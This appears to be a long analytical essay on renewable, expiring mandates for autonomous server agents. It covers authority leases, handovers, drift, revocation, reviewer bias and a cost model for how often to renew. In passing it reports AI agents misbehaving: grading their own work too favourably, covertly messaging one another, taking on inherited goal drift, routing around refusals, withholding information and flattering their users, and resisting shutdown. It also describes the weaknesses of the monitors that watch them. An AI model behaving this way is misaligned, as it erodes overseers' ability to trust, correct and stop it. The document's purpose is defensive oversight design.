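Companies can't rely on technical limits to provide the breaks that a renewable mandate needs. When agents had to start afresh every few hours, a monthly stop added little disruption. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* claims that Fable 5 keeps applying a user's context and preferences through tasks that take days. If later models can do the same for months, control will be the only reason to stop them every month.

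Fresh starts still have uses. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, suggests considering a new context instead of compaction, because Anthropic's latest models are extremely good at working out the state of a job from the files.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the harness, the agent's workspace and the session record in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. The company then moved the record to a durable log outside both the container and the context window. The log is append-only, so software can add events but not change old ones. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also check the log for details that a summary left out.

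That last ability becomes more important the longer a job runs. Suppose, using invented figures, that the server agent summarizes its context every six hours, working from the previous summary, and that each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a given fact. After thirty days and 120 summaries, the chance that the fact is still there is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. A durable log would still contain the fact, but the agent has to know to look for it.

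### A new session is not a renewal

All 120 of those summaries fall within one mandate, as would 120 separate sessions if the agent used resets instead. No human decides anything when the context window fills up, so the agent keeps the same authority and objective. The sessions make the work look bounded without giving anyone control over it, much like the five-minute experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch.

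A company can also renew a mandate without starting a new session. The head of operations could authorize another thirty days while the agent keeps all of March's conversation in its context. This would be a real renewal, because she could have refused, but it would not clear out what the agent had picked up in March. It seems sensible to start a fresh session at every renewal, even if the agent has many other sessions in between.

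Instructions about context limits can conflict with a mandate's time limit. Anthropic's sample prompt for agents whose context compacts automatically tells the model that it can keep working indefinitely, and ends, "Never artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining." This is reasonable advice about a full context window, but a server agent that applied it to its mandate might start a long migration at 23:30 on 30 March. The scope should state which limits are technical and which end the agent's authority.

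It would also be worth testing whether a mandate's end date causes something like context anxiety, making agents rush their work in the last few days of every month.

### What the next episode should inherit

April's agent most needs a record of facts and unfinished work. Without it, the agent might restart the half-complete database migration. AI Engineer recommends keeping a timestamped log of what the agent tried and whether it worked, along with an up-to-date description of the whole project.

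The next agent may believe notes that are wrong. Anthropic found that agents assessing their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator agent did better, but only after several rounds of adjustment. Its early versions found real problems, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. The handover should therefore include a test result for any important claim, such as a claim that the backups work.

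Lessons are more general than facts. March's agent may have learned that one machine needs two restarts after every update. If the company discards that lesson, April's agent will waste time learning it again. But agents can also learn bad habits. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program, stores it as its normal procedure, and so never finds the better way. The paper classes this as procedural drift.

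An agent can now accumulate lessons that nobody chose to save. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, saves relevant memories automatically. Anthropic used to encourage users to save them with a keyboard shortcut. The head of operations should make sure that the handover includes any such memories, so that she can see them before she renews the agent.

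Plans that the agent wrote for itself are riskier. The four-month migration needs a plan, or April's agent may do the steps in the wrong order. But suppose the plan also includes bringing all the company's accounts under one login after the migration. Nobody authorized that, yet April's agent may read it as an instruction. A series of agents could then pursue a long-term aim through their notes, even if none of the models had a beyond-episode goal. The head of operations can avoid this by treating the plan as a proposal, copying the steps she wants into April's objective and deleting the rest.

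Credentials should not carry over. Keeping them would defeat the purpose of the lease, and the company loses almost nothing by dropping them, because its access system can issue new ones. In the hosted service that Anthropic describes, credentials stay out of reach of the environment where the model's code runs. For many tools, a separate proxy takes the credentials from a vault and makes the call, so the agent never sees them and can't copy them into its notes.

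Sub-agents that are still running on 30 March are harder to deal with. Stopping them wastes their unfinished work and may leave an operation incomplete. If they continue, part of March's mandate continues with them, and they may spend money that is not included in April's budget. They may also pass information to April's agent outside the handover. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages with one another. The simplest rule is to stop all sub-agents shortly before the episode ends and let April's agent start new ones if it needs them.

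### Drift within and between sessions

Drift is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour, task or permissions from what someone authorized. A fresh start might remove drift that built up within a session, but only if the new session doesn't inherit it.

*Technical Report* (2025) tested whether language-model agents kept to a goal they were given. All of them drifted under pressure from competing goals, and they drifted more after longer periods spent on something that served the main goal indirectly. The amount of drift varied a lot between models, and stating the goal strongly in the instructions reduced it significantly. This gives some support to restating the objective at every renewal, although the experiments didn't involve renewals.

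*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), the most relevant follow-up, tested newer models in a simulated stock-trading environment. Most of them kept to their goal even under adversarial pressure. But when the models were given the record of a weaker agent's work in their context and had to continue from it, those that had resisted drift on their own often adopted the weaker agent's drift in several settings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it. A model's general tendency to follow higher-priority instructions was a poor guide to whether it would drift.

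A company that replaces its agent with a better model for the next episode may not get rid of the old agent's drift if it hands over the full transcript. The experiment doesn't show that a short list of facts would have the same effect. A transcript shows the new model a pattern of behaviour to continue, unlike a note about when a certificate expires.

*Agent Drift* (2026) suggests that such patterns take hold because an agent's outputs return as its inputs, through the conversation or a shared memory, so small errors and habits can grow. The paper's example is a single wordy answer that sets a precedent for more.

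An agent's manner can also begin to drift early. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied whether models depart from their usual way of responding, using 57 long coding sessions from consenting users. The researchers compared 23 models on one session. In a session with 1,242 turns, they took 12 snapshots and measured the change with and without another language model as judge. Both methods showed the same broad shift.

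This drift didn't necessarily grow with session length. It could be present at the earliest point measured and continue through later compactions. If that is typical, shorter sessions may help less than expected, and compaction is a poor substitute for a fresh start. However, a change of manner is much less serious than a change of goal, and *ContextEcho* doesn't show that one leads to the other.

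*Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a more direct test of memory, in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memories under the edited description, and then restored the original. In one run, the agent's behaviour stayed almost as far from its starting point after the restoration as before it. The memories probably carried the change forward. But the measure compares the meaning of the agent's outputs, so part of the difference could be that the memories led it to discuss other topics.

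Clearing the memories as well brings the drift to zero, because the model then receives exactly the same input as at the start and, apart from random variation, gives the same output. This is reassuring for a company that wants a clean break, but the agent also forgets about the migration.

Even accurate memories can cause trouble. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when preferences stored in memory affect decisions they don't apply to. Suppose the server agent remembers that its manager worries about costs. That memory is useful when the agent rents extra capacity, but it might also lead the agent to keep fewer backups.

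Researchers wrote 105 scenarios across seven professional fields, with preferences such as impatience and tolerance for risk, and compared how often eight models chose worse settings for a tool. The rates were 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. The problem persisted in three widely used memory systems, and neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved it. The researchers had refined the scenarios to expose the weakness, so rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

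One way to detect drift in the memory itself is to compare it with a trusted record, which for the server agent could be the company's own logs. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes converting both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measuring the distance between them. This would probably detect broad changes better than small, serious ones. For example, "the backups passed their test" and "the backups did not pass their test" use nearly the same words, and their embeddings may well be close together.

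On this evidence, the safest handover would be short and factual and go to an agent with an empty context. The company can keep the full transcript in an archive, where April's agent can look up a particular event without reading everything that came before it. But none of these experiments tested this arrangement.

### When a changed agent needs a new mandate

Suppose a provider replaces the model behind the server agent on 12 March. The credentials still work and the scope is valid for another eighteen days, but the head of operations made her decision about a different agent. An expiry date alone would not prompt a new decision until the end of the month.

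Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that every grant of authority should include two extra limits. One is a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that the grant can survive. If any other kind of change occurs, software outside the agent suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. The other is a fixed ceiling on the effects the agent may ever have under the grant. At any time t, its active authority is

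Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the set of permissions proposed for the agent at that moment, B is the ceiling, and the symbol ∩ keeps only what is in both. The agent's authority can shrink freely. It can grow if the agent meets conditions set in advance, but never beyond B.

For example, the head of operations might set a ceiling that includes changes to the customer database but not the deletion of backups. The agent starts without the database permission and gets it after two weeks of successful updates. No number of successful updates would allow it to delete backups, because only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang insist on this limit because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results, and would otherwise have partial control over its own privileges.

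They list six kinds of change that might make a grant out of date. The examples here apply them to the server agent.

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The provider replaces the model | Assess the agent again; continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Tools and access | The agent gets access to another cloud service | Work out what it can now do, then narrow its permissions or request a new grant |
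| Delegation | It starts a sub-agent for the migration | Give the sub-agent less authority, tied to its subtask |
| Phase of the task | It moves from testing an update to installing it on the live shop | Require a separate check before the new phase |
| Sources it trusts | It saves instructions from a supplier's website in its notes | Record where they came from and review them before risky actions |
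| Enforcement | Someone switches off logging | Block the agent until a higher authority approves the change |

The phase of the task is the easiest of these to overlook, because when it changes, the agent and its tools can stay the same and only the consequences of the agent's next action differ.

It is hard to decide which changes belong in the envelope. If the company cancelled the grant after any change, the server agent would hardly ever be working, because it updates its notes constantly. Allowing every change would leave the company relying on the end date alone again. A sensible middle course would be to let the agent add facts to its notes and install minor software updates, but suspend it when its model or tools change.

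Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings users have set. The proof holds only if every protected action passes through software the agent can't control, and if that software correctly determines what each action could do. A change the software doesn't detect can break the second condition, for instance when a tool keeps its name but begins calling a different remote service. The proof also doesn't show that the changed agent is acceptable, which is why the envelope is necessary. Zhang and Zhang haven't yet measured how often harmless changes would suspend useful agents, and that rate may decide whether companies would tolerate the system.

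### Replacements, copies and rollbacks

A company may also replace its agent, run several copies of it, or go back to an earlier version. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) show that each of these can increase the authority in use even when every agent stays within its limits.

Like sub-agents with identical budgets, copies can overspend, so Zhu and Wang require them to divide the original's remaining authority. If the server agent has $1,000 left and splits in two, the copies might get $600 and $400, but not $1,000 each. Two copies could also split a forbidden combination of permissions, with one reading sensitive data and the other sending messages outside the company.

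If the company replaces an agent in two steps, its software could crash after activating the new agent but before disabling the old one, leaving both able to act. Zhu and Wang make both changes in a single operation, so no action can occur while both agents are active.

A less obvious problem is that rolling back an agent can erase its record of recent spending. Suppose the server agent has spent $3,000 of its $4,000 monthly budget by 20 March, when an update to the agent goes wrong. An engineer restores the version from 10 March, which had spent only $1,200. If the old budget record is restored too, the agent appears to have $2,800 left, and the month's total could reach $5,800. Zhu and Wang treat the restored version as a new agent with old code, so it needs a fresh authorization, and the $3,000 already spent still counts against the budget.

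If the head of operations cancels an agent's authority, every copy and successor that depends on that authority loses its own too. A copy that was offline at the time finds this out when it next tries to act.

The designers tested the software on 32 prepared decisions in each of two set-ups. It made all of them correctly, permitting 28 actions in total and refusing 36. They also repeated the decisions with two existing self-modifying agents. These tests show that the software follows its rules on cases they had thought of. The guarantees still depend on the company registering every copy and sending every protected action through the system, which would be difficult if engineers can start an agent on a laptop.

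A renewable mandate fits this scheme well because each renewal already comes with a new credential. April's agent may run the same software and read March's notes, but anything that still depends on March's grant stops working, including any forgotten copy.

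## The human decision to renew

The server agent can work on 31 March only if somebody has decided that it should. Most software permissions instead continue until a person removes them. Cyber Daily's August 2026 op-ed *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions* proposes reversing this default with an "authority lease", which gives an agent permission to do a defined job for a defined period. The permission then ends unless a named human owner revalidates it.

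Mandates are made to expire because people stop noticing things that work. After a few weeks, a temporary account becomes part of the infrastructure, a pilot project takes on more important work, and new staff inherit a workflow they didn't design. These changes increase the risk without anyone intending it, and an expiry date gives someone an occasion to notice.

### What an authority lease contains

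The op-ed lists five contents. For the server agent they might look like this:

1. A human owner who remains accountable for the agent's behaviour. This is the head of operations by name, not "the operations team".
2. A narrow business purpose in ordinary language: keep the online shop reachable and its software up to date.
3. The systems, data and actions the agent may access.
4. A fixed expiration or review date. The company should choose expiration, because if nobody turns up for a review, the agent keeps its authority.
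5. The evidence that renewal will require, such as completed tasks, exception rates, human interventions, security alerts and changes in the underlying work.

The fifth item is the main addition to the scope that the head of operations already writes. If she decides on 1 March what she wants to see at the end of the month, she is less likely to settle for whatever the agent provides.

A named owner also gives other people someone to hold responsible. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check it against what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They add that few documented deployments reliably allow all three. If a customer's order disappears during the database migration, the company should be able to look at the lease and see who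 authorized an agent to touch that database. The name is much less useful if the same person is named on forty leases.

If an agent stops by default, it can stop when nobody wants it to, because someone forgot to renew its lease or because the head of operations was ill at the end of March. It is better to name a deputy who can grant a single extra week, for restarts and security updates only. The deputy doesn't need to know much to do that safely, and the migration can wait a week. A script that renews the lease whenever the head of operations doesn't respond would bring back the open-ended mandate.

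### The four renewal questions

Cyber Daily suggests that the owner answer four questions five days before the lease ends. For the server agent, that is 25 March. The answers here are invented.

*Is the original purpose still valid?* The shop still needs its servers, but the company moved its product photographs to an outside provider on 9 March. The agent no longer has to look after the machines that stored them.

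*Does the agent still need every permission it has?* It didn't rent any extra capacity in March, but it may need to in November, when the shop is busiest. The head of operations could remove the permission to rent capacity now and restore it in the autumn.

*What human interventions or exceptions occurred?* Engineers intervened twice, both times on the payment server, which suggests a problem with that server or with the agent's instructions for it. Zero interventions would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent needed no help or that nobody was watching.

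One question at renewal is what the business impact would be if the agent acted incorrectly tomorrow. On 1 March, the worst likely result was an outage. On 25 March, the agent is halfway through moving the customer database, so a mistake could lose orders. A review that looked only at past performance would miss this increase in risk.

The op-ed recommends a trial with three agents on 30-day leases. The company would count the permissions it removed, integrations it no longer needed, cases of unclear ownership, recurring rescues by humans, and agents whose authority was no longer justified. The op-ed reports no results from such a trial. Counting the renewals that changed nothing would also be useful, since a long run of them means either that the terms were right or that nobody was reading the terms before renewing.

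### Renewing, narrowing, widening, replacing or ending

The head of operations has more choices than yes and no, and they need different evidence.

| Decision | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew on the same terms | Another thirty days | The company's own records show that the agent met its targets, and nothing important about the agent or the work has changed |
| Narrow | Remove the permission to rent capacity | The agent didn't use the permission, or misused it |
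| Widen | Let the agent change the payment system | Supervised trials of that particular action, and a tested way to reverse it |
| Replace the agent | Use a different model | Repeated faults that better instructions didn't fix, and a trial of the replacement on the same work |
| End the work | Close the old shop | The purpose has gone, and somebody has checked what still depends on the servers |

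Weak evidence is enough to narrow the agent's permissions, because the company can restore a permission in minutes if the agent turns out to need it. Widening them should require much stronger evidence. A month of successful restarts is very weak evidence that the agent can safely change the payment system.

Reviewers can easily treat an old approval as covering a new action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this error in an automated reviewer, a second model that Anthropic built to decide whether its coding agent, Claude Code, may take an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

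### Evidence the agent can't edit

The head of operations knows less about March than the agent does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who may not do what the principal wants. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI. The principal can't tell before choosing an agent how well it will do her particular job, and afterwards she may be unable to tell whether it did the job well. She has both problems at once when she decides whether to renew.

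The law partly addresses this by requiring human agents to disclose material facts, including their own breaches of duty. Kolt points out that it is unclear how to establish what an AI agent "knows", and that AI systems can already withhold information strategically and flatter the people they work for. The head of operations therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

The handover, the explanations and the list of faults are the agent's own account of itself. The access system's logs, the cloud provider's bill and an outside service that loads the shop's home page every minute provide independent evidence. The agent can run a backup test, but it shouldn't be able to change the test or the recorded result.

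Anthropic's tests of its automated reviewer provide some evidence for keeping the two kinds apart. The reviewer sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's messages or the output of its tools. Anthropic hid the messages so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the messages and tool output, the reviewer did worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions. When Anthropic showed it only the agent's actions, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

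This suggests that the head of operations could read the scope and the logs first, write down a provisional decision, and only then open the handover. If the handover changes her mind, she should be able to say which fact did it. This is tentative because people don't read like models and Anthropic had only 52 real examples of agents overstepping. A reviewer who isn't swayed by the agent's prose can also still miss serious actions. The finished system missed 17% of those examples, while blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

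A month of logs is also too long to read in full. Suppose the agent took 20,000 actions in March and three were seriously wrong. If the head of operations read 100 at random, she would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing at least one of the three. She would do better to read every irreversible action, every use of customer data and every request that the access system refused. Refusals are informative because agents look for other ways to proceed after a denial, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes. In Anthropic's system, three refusals in a row or twenty in total stop the agent and bring in a human.

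Logs are a poor way to find neglected tasks, because a backup test that never happened leaves no entry. To find them, the person deciding whether to renew the mandate needs a list of what the agent should have done, to compare with what it did.

### Habit and misplaced trust

There are good reasons to doubt that people can review an AI agent's work properly, as renewable mandates require. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output over other available evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed problems that it failed to flag. They also followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it, and they did worse overall than people who had no aid.

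For AI agents, most of the evidence concerns requests to approve single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these requests and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show inattention, because users would be right to accept nearly all of the requests if nearly all were harmless. To measure how well people judge requests, researchers need to know which ones should have been refused.

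*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that meets this condition. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

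Participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they had to decide on, depending on the group. The group that set rules in advance did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every case, apparently because they hardly used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

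The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause, and approving a pretend purchase differs from approving a real one. Still, the result is a warning for renewals. A head of operations who doubts a permission may renew it and plan to keep an eye on it. This is much like choosing "ask", and it postpones the decision until a busy moment in April.

Anthropic also published data in February 2026 on how people's supervision changes with experience. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

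The approval figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic cautions that the default setting requires approval for every action, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users and may have differed from the others at the start.

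Experienced users may have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble, so these figures don't show that they stop supervising. Someone who approves each action in advance has less need to interrupt than someone who lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. Watching for trouble is roughly what the head of operations has to do during the month under a renewable mandate, but the figures don't measure how much trouble the users missed.

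In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners reported that they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or habit rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and files, found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, people had switched off approval altogether, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as a routine-looking command that could run any code hidden in a script.

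People get far fewer requests when renewals are monthly, so fatigue should be less of a problem. But the requests can still be uninformative, and after eleven uneventful months a person may approve the twelfth renewal as automatically as they would click through a prompt. None of these studies measured renewals, so how well people would handle them is unknown.

Many companies already ask managers to confirm from time to time that each employee still needs their access, and the usual complaint is that managers confirm everything. The tianpan.co blog post *The Day-One Permissions Nobody Revoked on Day Ninety* (2026) predicts the same for agents unless every grant has a written justification, because an engineer who can't tell which permissions matter will renew them all. It calls the result "standing privilege wearing a clock". This is one practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but it is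 plausible because removing a permission that turns out to matter causes an outage the engineer is blamed for, while keeping an unnecessary one usually causes no problems.

### Testing the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its overseer notices them. For the server agent, someone on the security team could add a false claim to the copy of the handover that the head of operations reads, such as a successful backup test that the logs contradict. The error should appear only in the handover, never in the live system, and the security team must remove it before April's agent reads the handover.

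The company would learn her detection rate slowly from one planted error a month. If she caught six out of twelve in a year, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Planting several at once would give a better estimate, and even a single missed error is a reason to look at how she reviews.

The paper also recommends that overseers should not benefit from approving the output. This conflicts with the authority lease, whose owner is usually the person who wants the work done. The head of operations has a budget and an uptime target, and the agent helps with both. A reasonable compromise is for her to propose the renewal and answer for it, while someone from security or finance checks the evidence and can block the renewal. Occasionally changing the checker would also help, although a new one will need time to learn what a normal month looks like.

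An agent could make a review worse by adapting to the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a Google DeepMind prediction that attackers will present harmless-looking summaries because reviewers trust them. The company could reduce both risks by requiring the agent to answer the same questions in the same order in every monthly handover report.

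### Laws that expire

Legislatures have long used the same device, the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

By contrast, Congress gave sixteen of the surveillance provisions in the 2001 Patriot Act an end date in 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two survived mostly on repeated extensions until March 2020, when they lapsed after the House and Senate failed to agree on a bill. Investigators could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

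The Patriot Act suggests ways a company's renewals could go wrong, though a few famous laws can't show how often sunset clauses lead to real scrutiny. The company might get tired of renewing and make the agent's authority permanent. An agent could lose its authority because two managers couldn't agree, though neither wanted it to stop. Exceptions for work in progress could keep an expired mandate going for months.

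Texas has a more thorough system for reviewing state agencies, usually every twelve years. Each agency writes an evaluation of itself, and the staff of a separate commission then investigate. This separation between self-evaluation and investigation is worth copying. Since 1977 the state has abolished several dozen agencies and continued most of the rest, often with changes. Some other states adopted sunset reviews and later dropped them, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

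The comparison with expiring laws fails in some important respects. An expiring law usually has opponents who will look for reasons to let it lapse, while nobody in the server company has an interest in arguing against the agent. The security checker's job is partly to make up for this. A provider can also replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a law keeps the same wording between renewals. And the effects of a law lapsing are often slow, but an unattended server may fail the same evening.

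### Why an agent is not an employee

Employers influence human workers with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt argues that these tools transfer badly to AI agents. An agent doesn't necessarily care about money or reputation, and designing one to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Refusing to renew an agent's mandate takes away its authority, but for the same reasons it is not a useful punishment. An agent that worked hard *because* it wanted to be renewed would be close to the influence-seekers that Redwood Research worries about.

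He adds that harm from AI agents often results from incompetence at an unfamiliar task, not from disloyalty. A reviewer who looks only for signs of bad intent will miss these failures. If the agent mishandled the payment server because it had never used that software, the right response is to narrow its scope or give it better instructions.

Kolt draws on older work on human agents to give another reason monitoring is difficult. People often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the job themselves, so they also lack the skill to check it. Using other AI agents as monitors might help with speed and volume, but those monitors can fail in the same ways. Monitoring also only identifies problems. A renewable mandate adds a consequence, because the agent's authority ends on the expiry date unless someone is satisfied with what the monitoring found.

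The head of operations isn't the agent's only principal. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law's assumption of a two-party relationship doesn't hold, because the companies that train, host and build applications on a model shape its behaviour along with its users. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for a change that the developer made without telling her. Her company should get a contractual right to notice of such changes before it makes her responsible for the agent's mandate.

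### Autonomy certificates

Part of the judgement could come from outside the company. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes that third parties issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role:

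1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's advice.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the user can only watch, or switch everything off.

The server agent is at about level 4. Its developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. A third party, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit such as METR, would run its own tests before issuing a certificate.

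The essay's proposed test begins with the agent working alone. If it doesn't reach a set success rate, the testers add approvals, then advice, and so on until it does. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that waits for approval will fail the first round, as it should. But an agent that isn't very good will also fail it, so the head of operations would need more than a low rating to know whether the agent is cautious or incompetent.

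A certificate covers a particular agent in a particular environment, and a change to either can invalidate it. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, though minor updates could get a faster review. The proposal sets no fixed end date, so a certificate and a lease would serve different purposes. The certificate would help the head of operations decide how much independence to allow, especially when she is considering widening the scope or changing models, but she couldn't use it to determine whether the shop still needs the agent in April.

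### Keeping refusal possible

A renewal is a real decision only if the company can refuse it. Kolt notes that stopping an AI agent may be costly or impractical if the agent works in a high-stakes setting or can resist being shut down. An access system outside the agent's control helps the company overcome that resistance, but it doesn't make stopping the agent less costly.

The effect of cost on the decision can be worked out roughly. Suppose that renewing the agent carries a probability *p* of a serious failure that would cost *H*, and that managing without the agent would cost *C*. On these terms alone, the head of operations should refuse when

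p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

If a serious failure would cost $200,000 and her engineers could take over for $6,000, she should refuse to renew once the probability of failure exceeds 3%. If the engineers have left and an emergency contractor would cost $80,000, she should renew at any probability below 40%. The agent and the evidence against it could be identical in both cases, but her dependence on the agent makes it sensible to accept a much greater risk in the second.

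This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. Each month it writes a few more scripts that only it uses, and the engineers do a little less of the work themselves. After two years, none of them remembers how to restart the payment server. The skill gap that makes monitoring difficult has widened, so the company is less able to judge the agent or replace it.

The most direct way to prevent this is to practise working without the agent. Once a quarter, during working hours, the company could suspend the agent's credentials for a day and have engineers do the essential maintenance from written instructions. The head of operations would record how long each task took. If restoring a failed server took two hours in March and nine in September, she would see that the company was becoming dependent while there was still time to act. She could also make a successful drill a condition of renewal.

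The company should also own the logs and handovers in a format that another agent can read. The scope can require the agent to use standard tools and to document any script it leaves running. A second agent from another supplier could do a small part of the work, so that the company has an alternative if the first supplier fails. This wouldn't help much if both suppliers use the same underlying model.

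Making partial refusals easy also helps. The head of operations may be unable to do without the agent altogether, but she can take away its access to the database for a month or return the payment server to the engineers. Each time she does, the company keeps some ability to do the work itself. If even a small reduction would stop the shop from working, the company has already lost most of its power to refuse, and it should rebuild that power before giving the agent more work.

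## How often to renew, and what it costs

The server agent's thirty-day renewal interval is arbitrary. Renewing more often gives the head of operations more chances to notice a problem, but each renewal takes staff time and risks ending the agent's authority by mistake. A simple calculation can suggest a better interval, and it also shows that careless reviews cancel most of the benefit of frequent ones.

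### How long drift goes unnoticed

Suppose that the agent begins to drift at a random moment, for example by skipping its backup tests. Let T be the renewal interval and d the chance that any one review detects the drift. On average, the next review is T/2 away. Each review that misses the drift adds another T. It takes 1/d reviews on average to detect the drift, so the average number of misses is 1/d − 1. The expected time that the drift goes unnoticed is therefore

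T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If each monthly review has a 50% chance of detecting drift, the drift goes unnoticed for an average of 30 × 1.5 = 45 days. If each weekly review has a 15% chance, the average is about 43 days, so the company would do about four times as many reviews to catch drift two days sooner. If the weekly reviews were as careful as the monthly ones, the average would fall to 10.5 days.

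Spreading the same hours over more reviews doesn't help much either. If two one-hour reviews are together as likely to detect drift as one two-hour review, each short review has about a 29% chance of detecting it, and holding one every fifteen days leaves drift unnoticed for 44 days.

These are averages, and some cases last much longer. If monthly reviews each detect drift half the time, one case in eight goes undetected through three reviews in a row.

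The formula also assumes that every review is an independent chance to detect the drift. If the head of operations never opens the log that would reveal the skipped backup tests, she will miss them whether she reviews monthly or weekly. Changing the reviewer or the log being checked might help.

Renewal can end some kinds of drift that nobody has noticed. If the company deletes leftover credentials and saved approvals at the end of each episode, they last half a renewal interval on average, even if the reviewer reads nothing. This is a good reason to renew fairly often, but the deletion doesn't remove bad habits that carry over to the next episode through the agent's notes.

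### The best interval

Let c be the cost of one review, h the number of times a day that the agent starts to drift (a small fraction), and L the damage per day while drift continues. The average daily cost is

c/T + hLT(1/d − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

T = √( c / (hL(1/d − 1/2)) )

Two hours of senior staff time at $200 an hour gives c = $400. If the agent drifts once a year, each day of drift costs $2,000, and d = 0.5, the best interval is about 7 days.

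| Renewal interval | Average time unnoticed | Reviews, per year | Damage, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 days | $146,000 | $3,000 | $149,000 |
| 7 days | 10.5 days | $20,900 | $21,000 | $41,900 |
| 14 days | 21 days | $10,400 | $42,000 | $52,400 |
| 30 days | 45 days | $4,900 | $90,000 | $94,900 |

The inputs are guesses, but the answer doesn't depend on them very strongly. Because of the square root, a company that overestimates the damage by a factor of four renews twice as often as it should, which raises its total cost by only 25%. Thirty days would be the best interval if drift cost about $108 a day.

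The company may do better by improving its reviews than by adding more. Suppose that spending $800 on each review, twice as much as before, raises d from 0.5 to 0.9. The best interval then becomes about 15 days, which halves the number of reviews, and the total cost falls to $37,800 a year.

Maintenance engineers use similar models to schedule inspections of machines. *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019) also assumes that a failure goes uncorrected until the next inspection. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) gives the expected downtime in an interval of length τ as

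∫₀^τ (τ − t) f(t) dt

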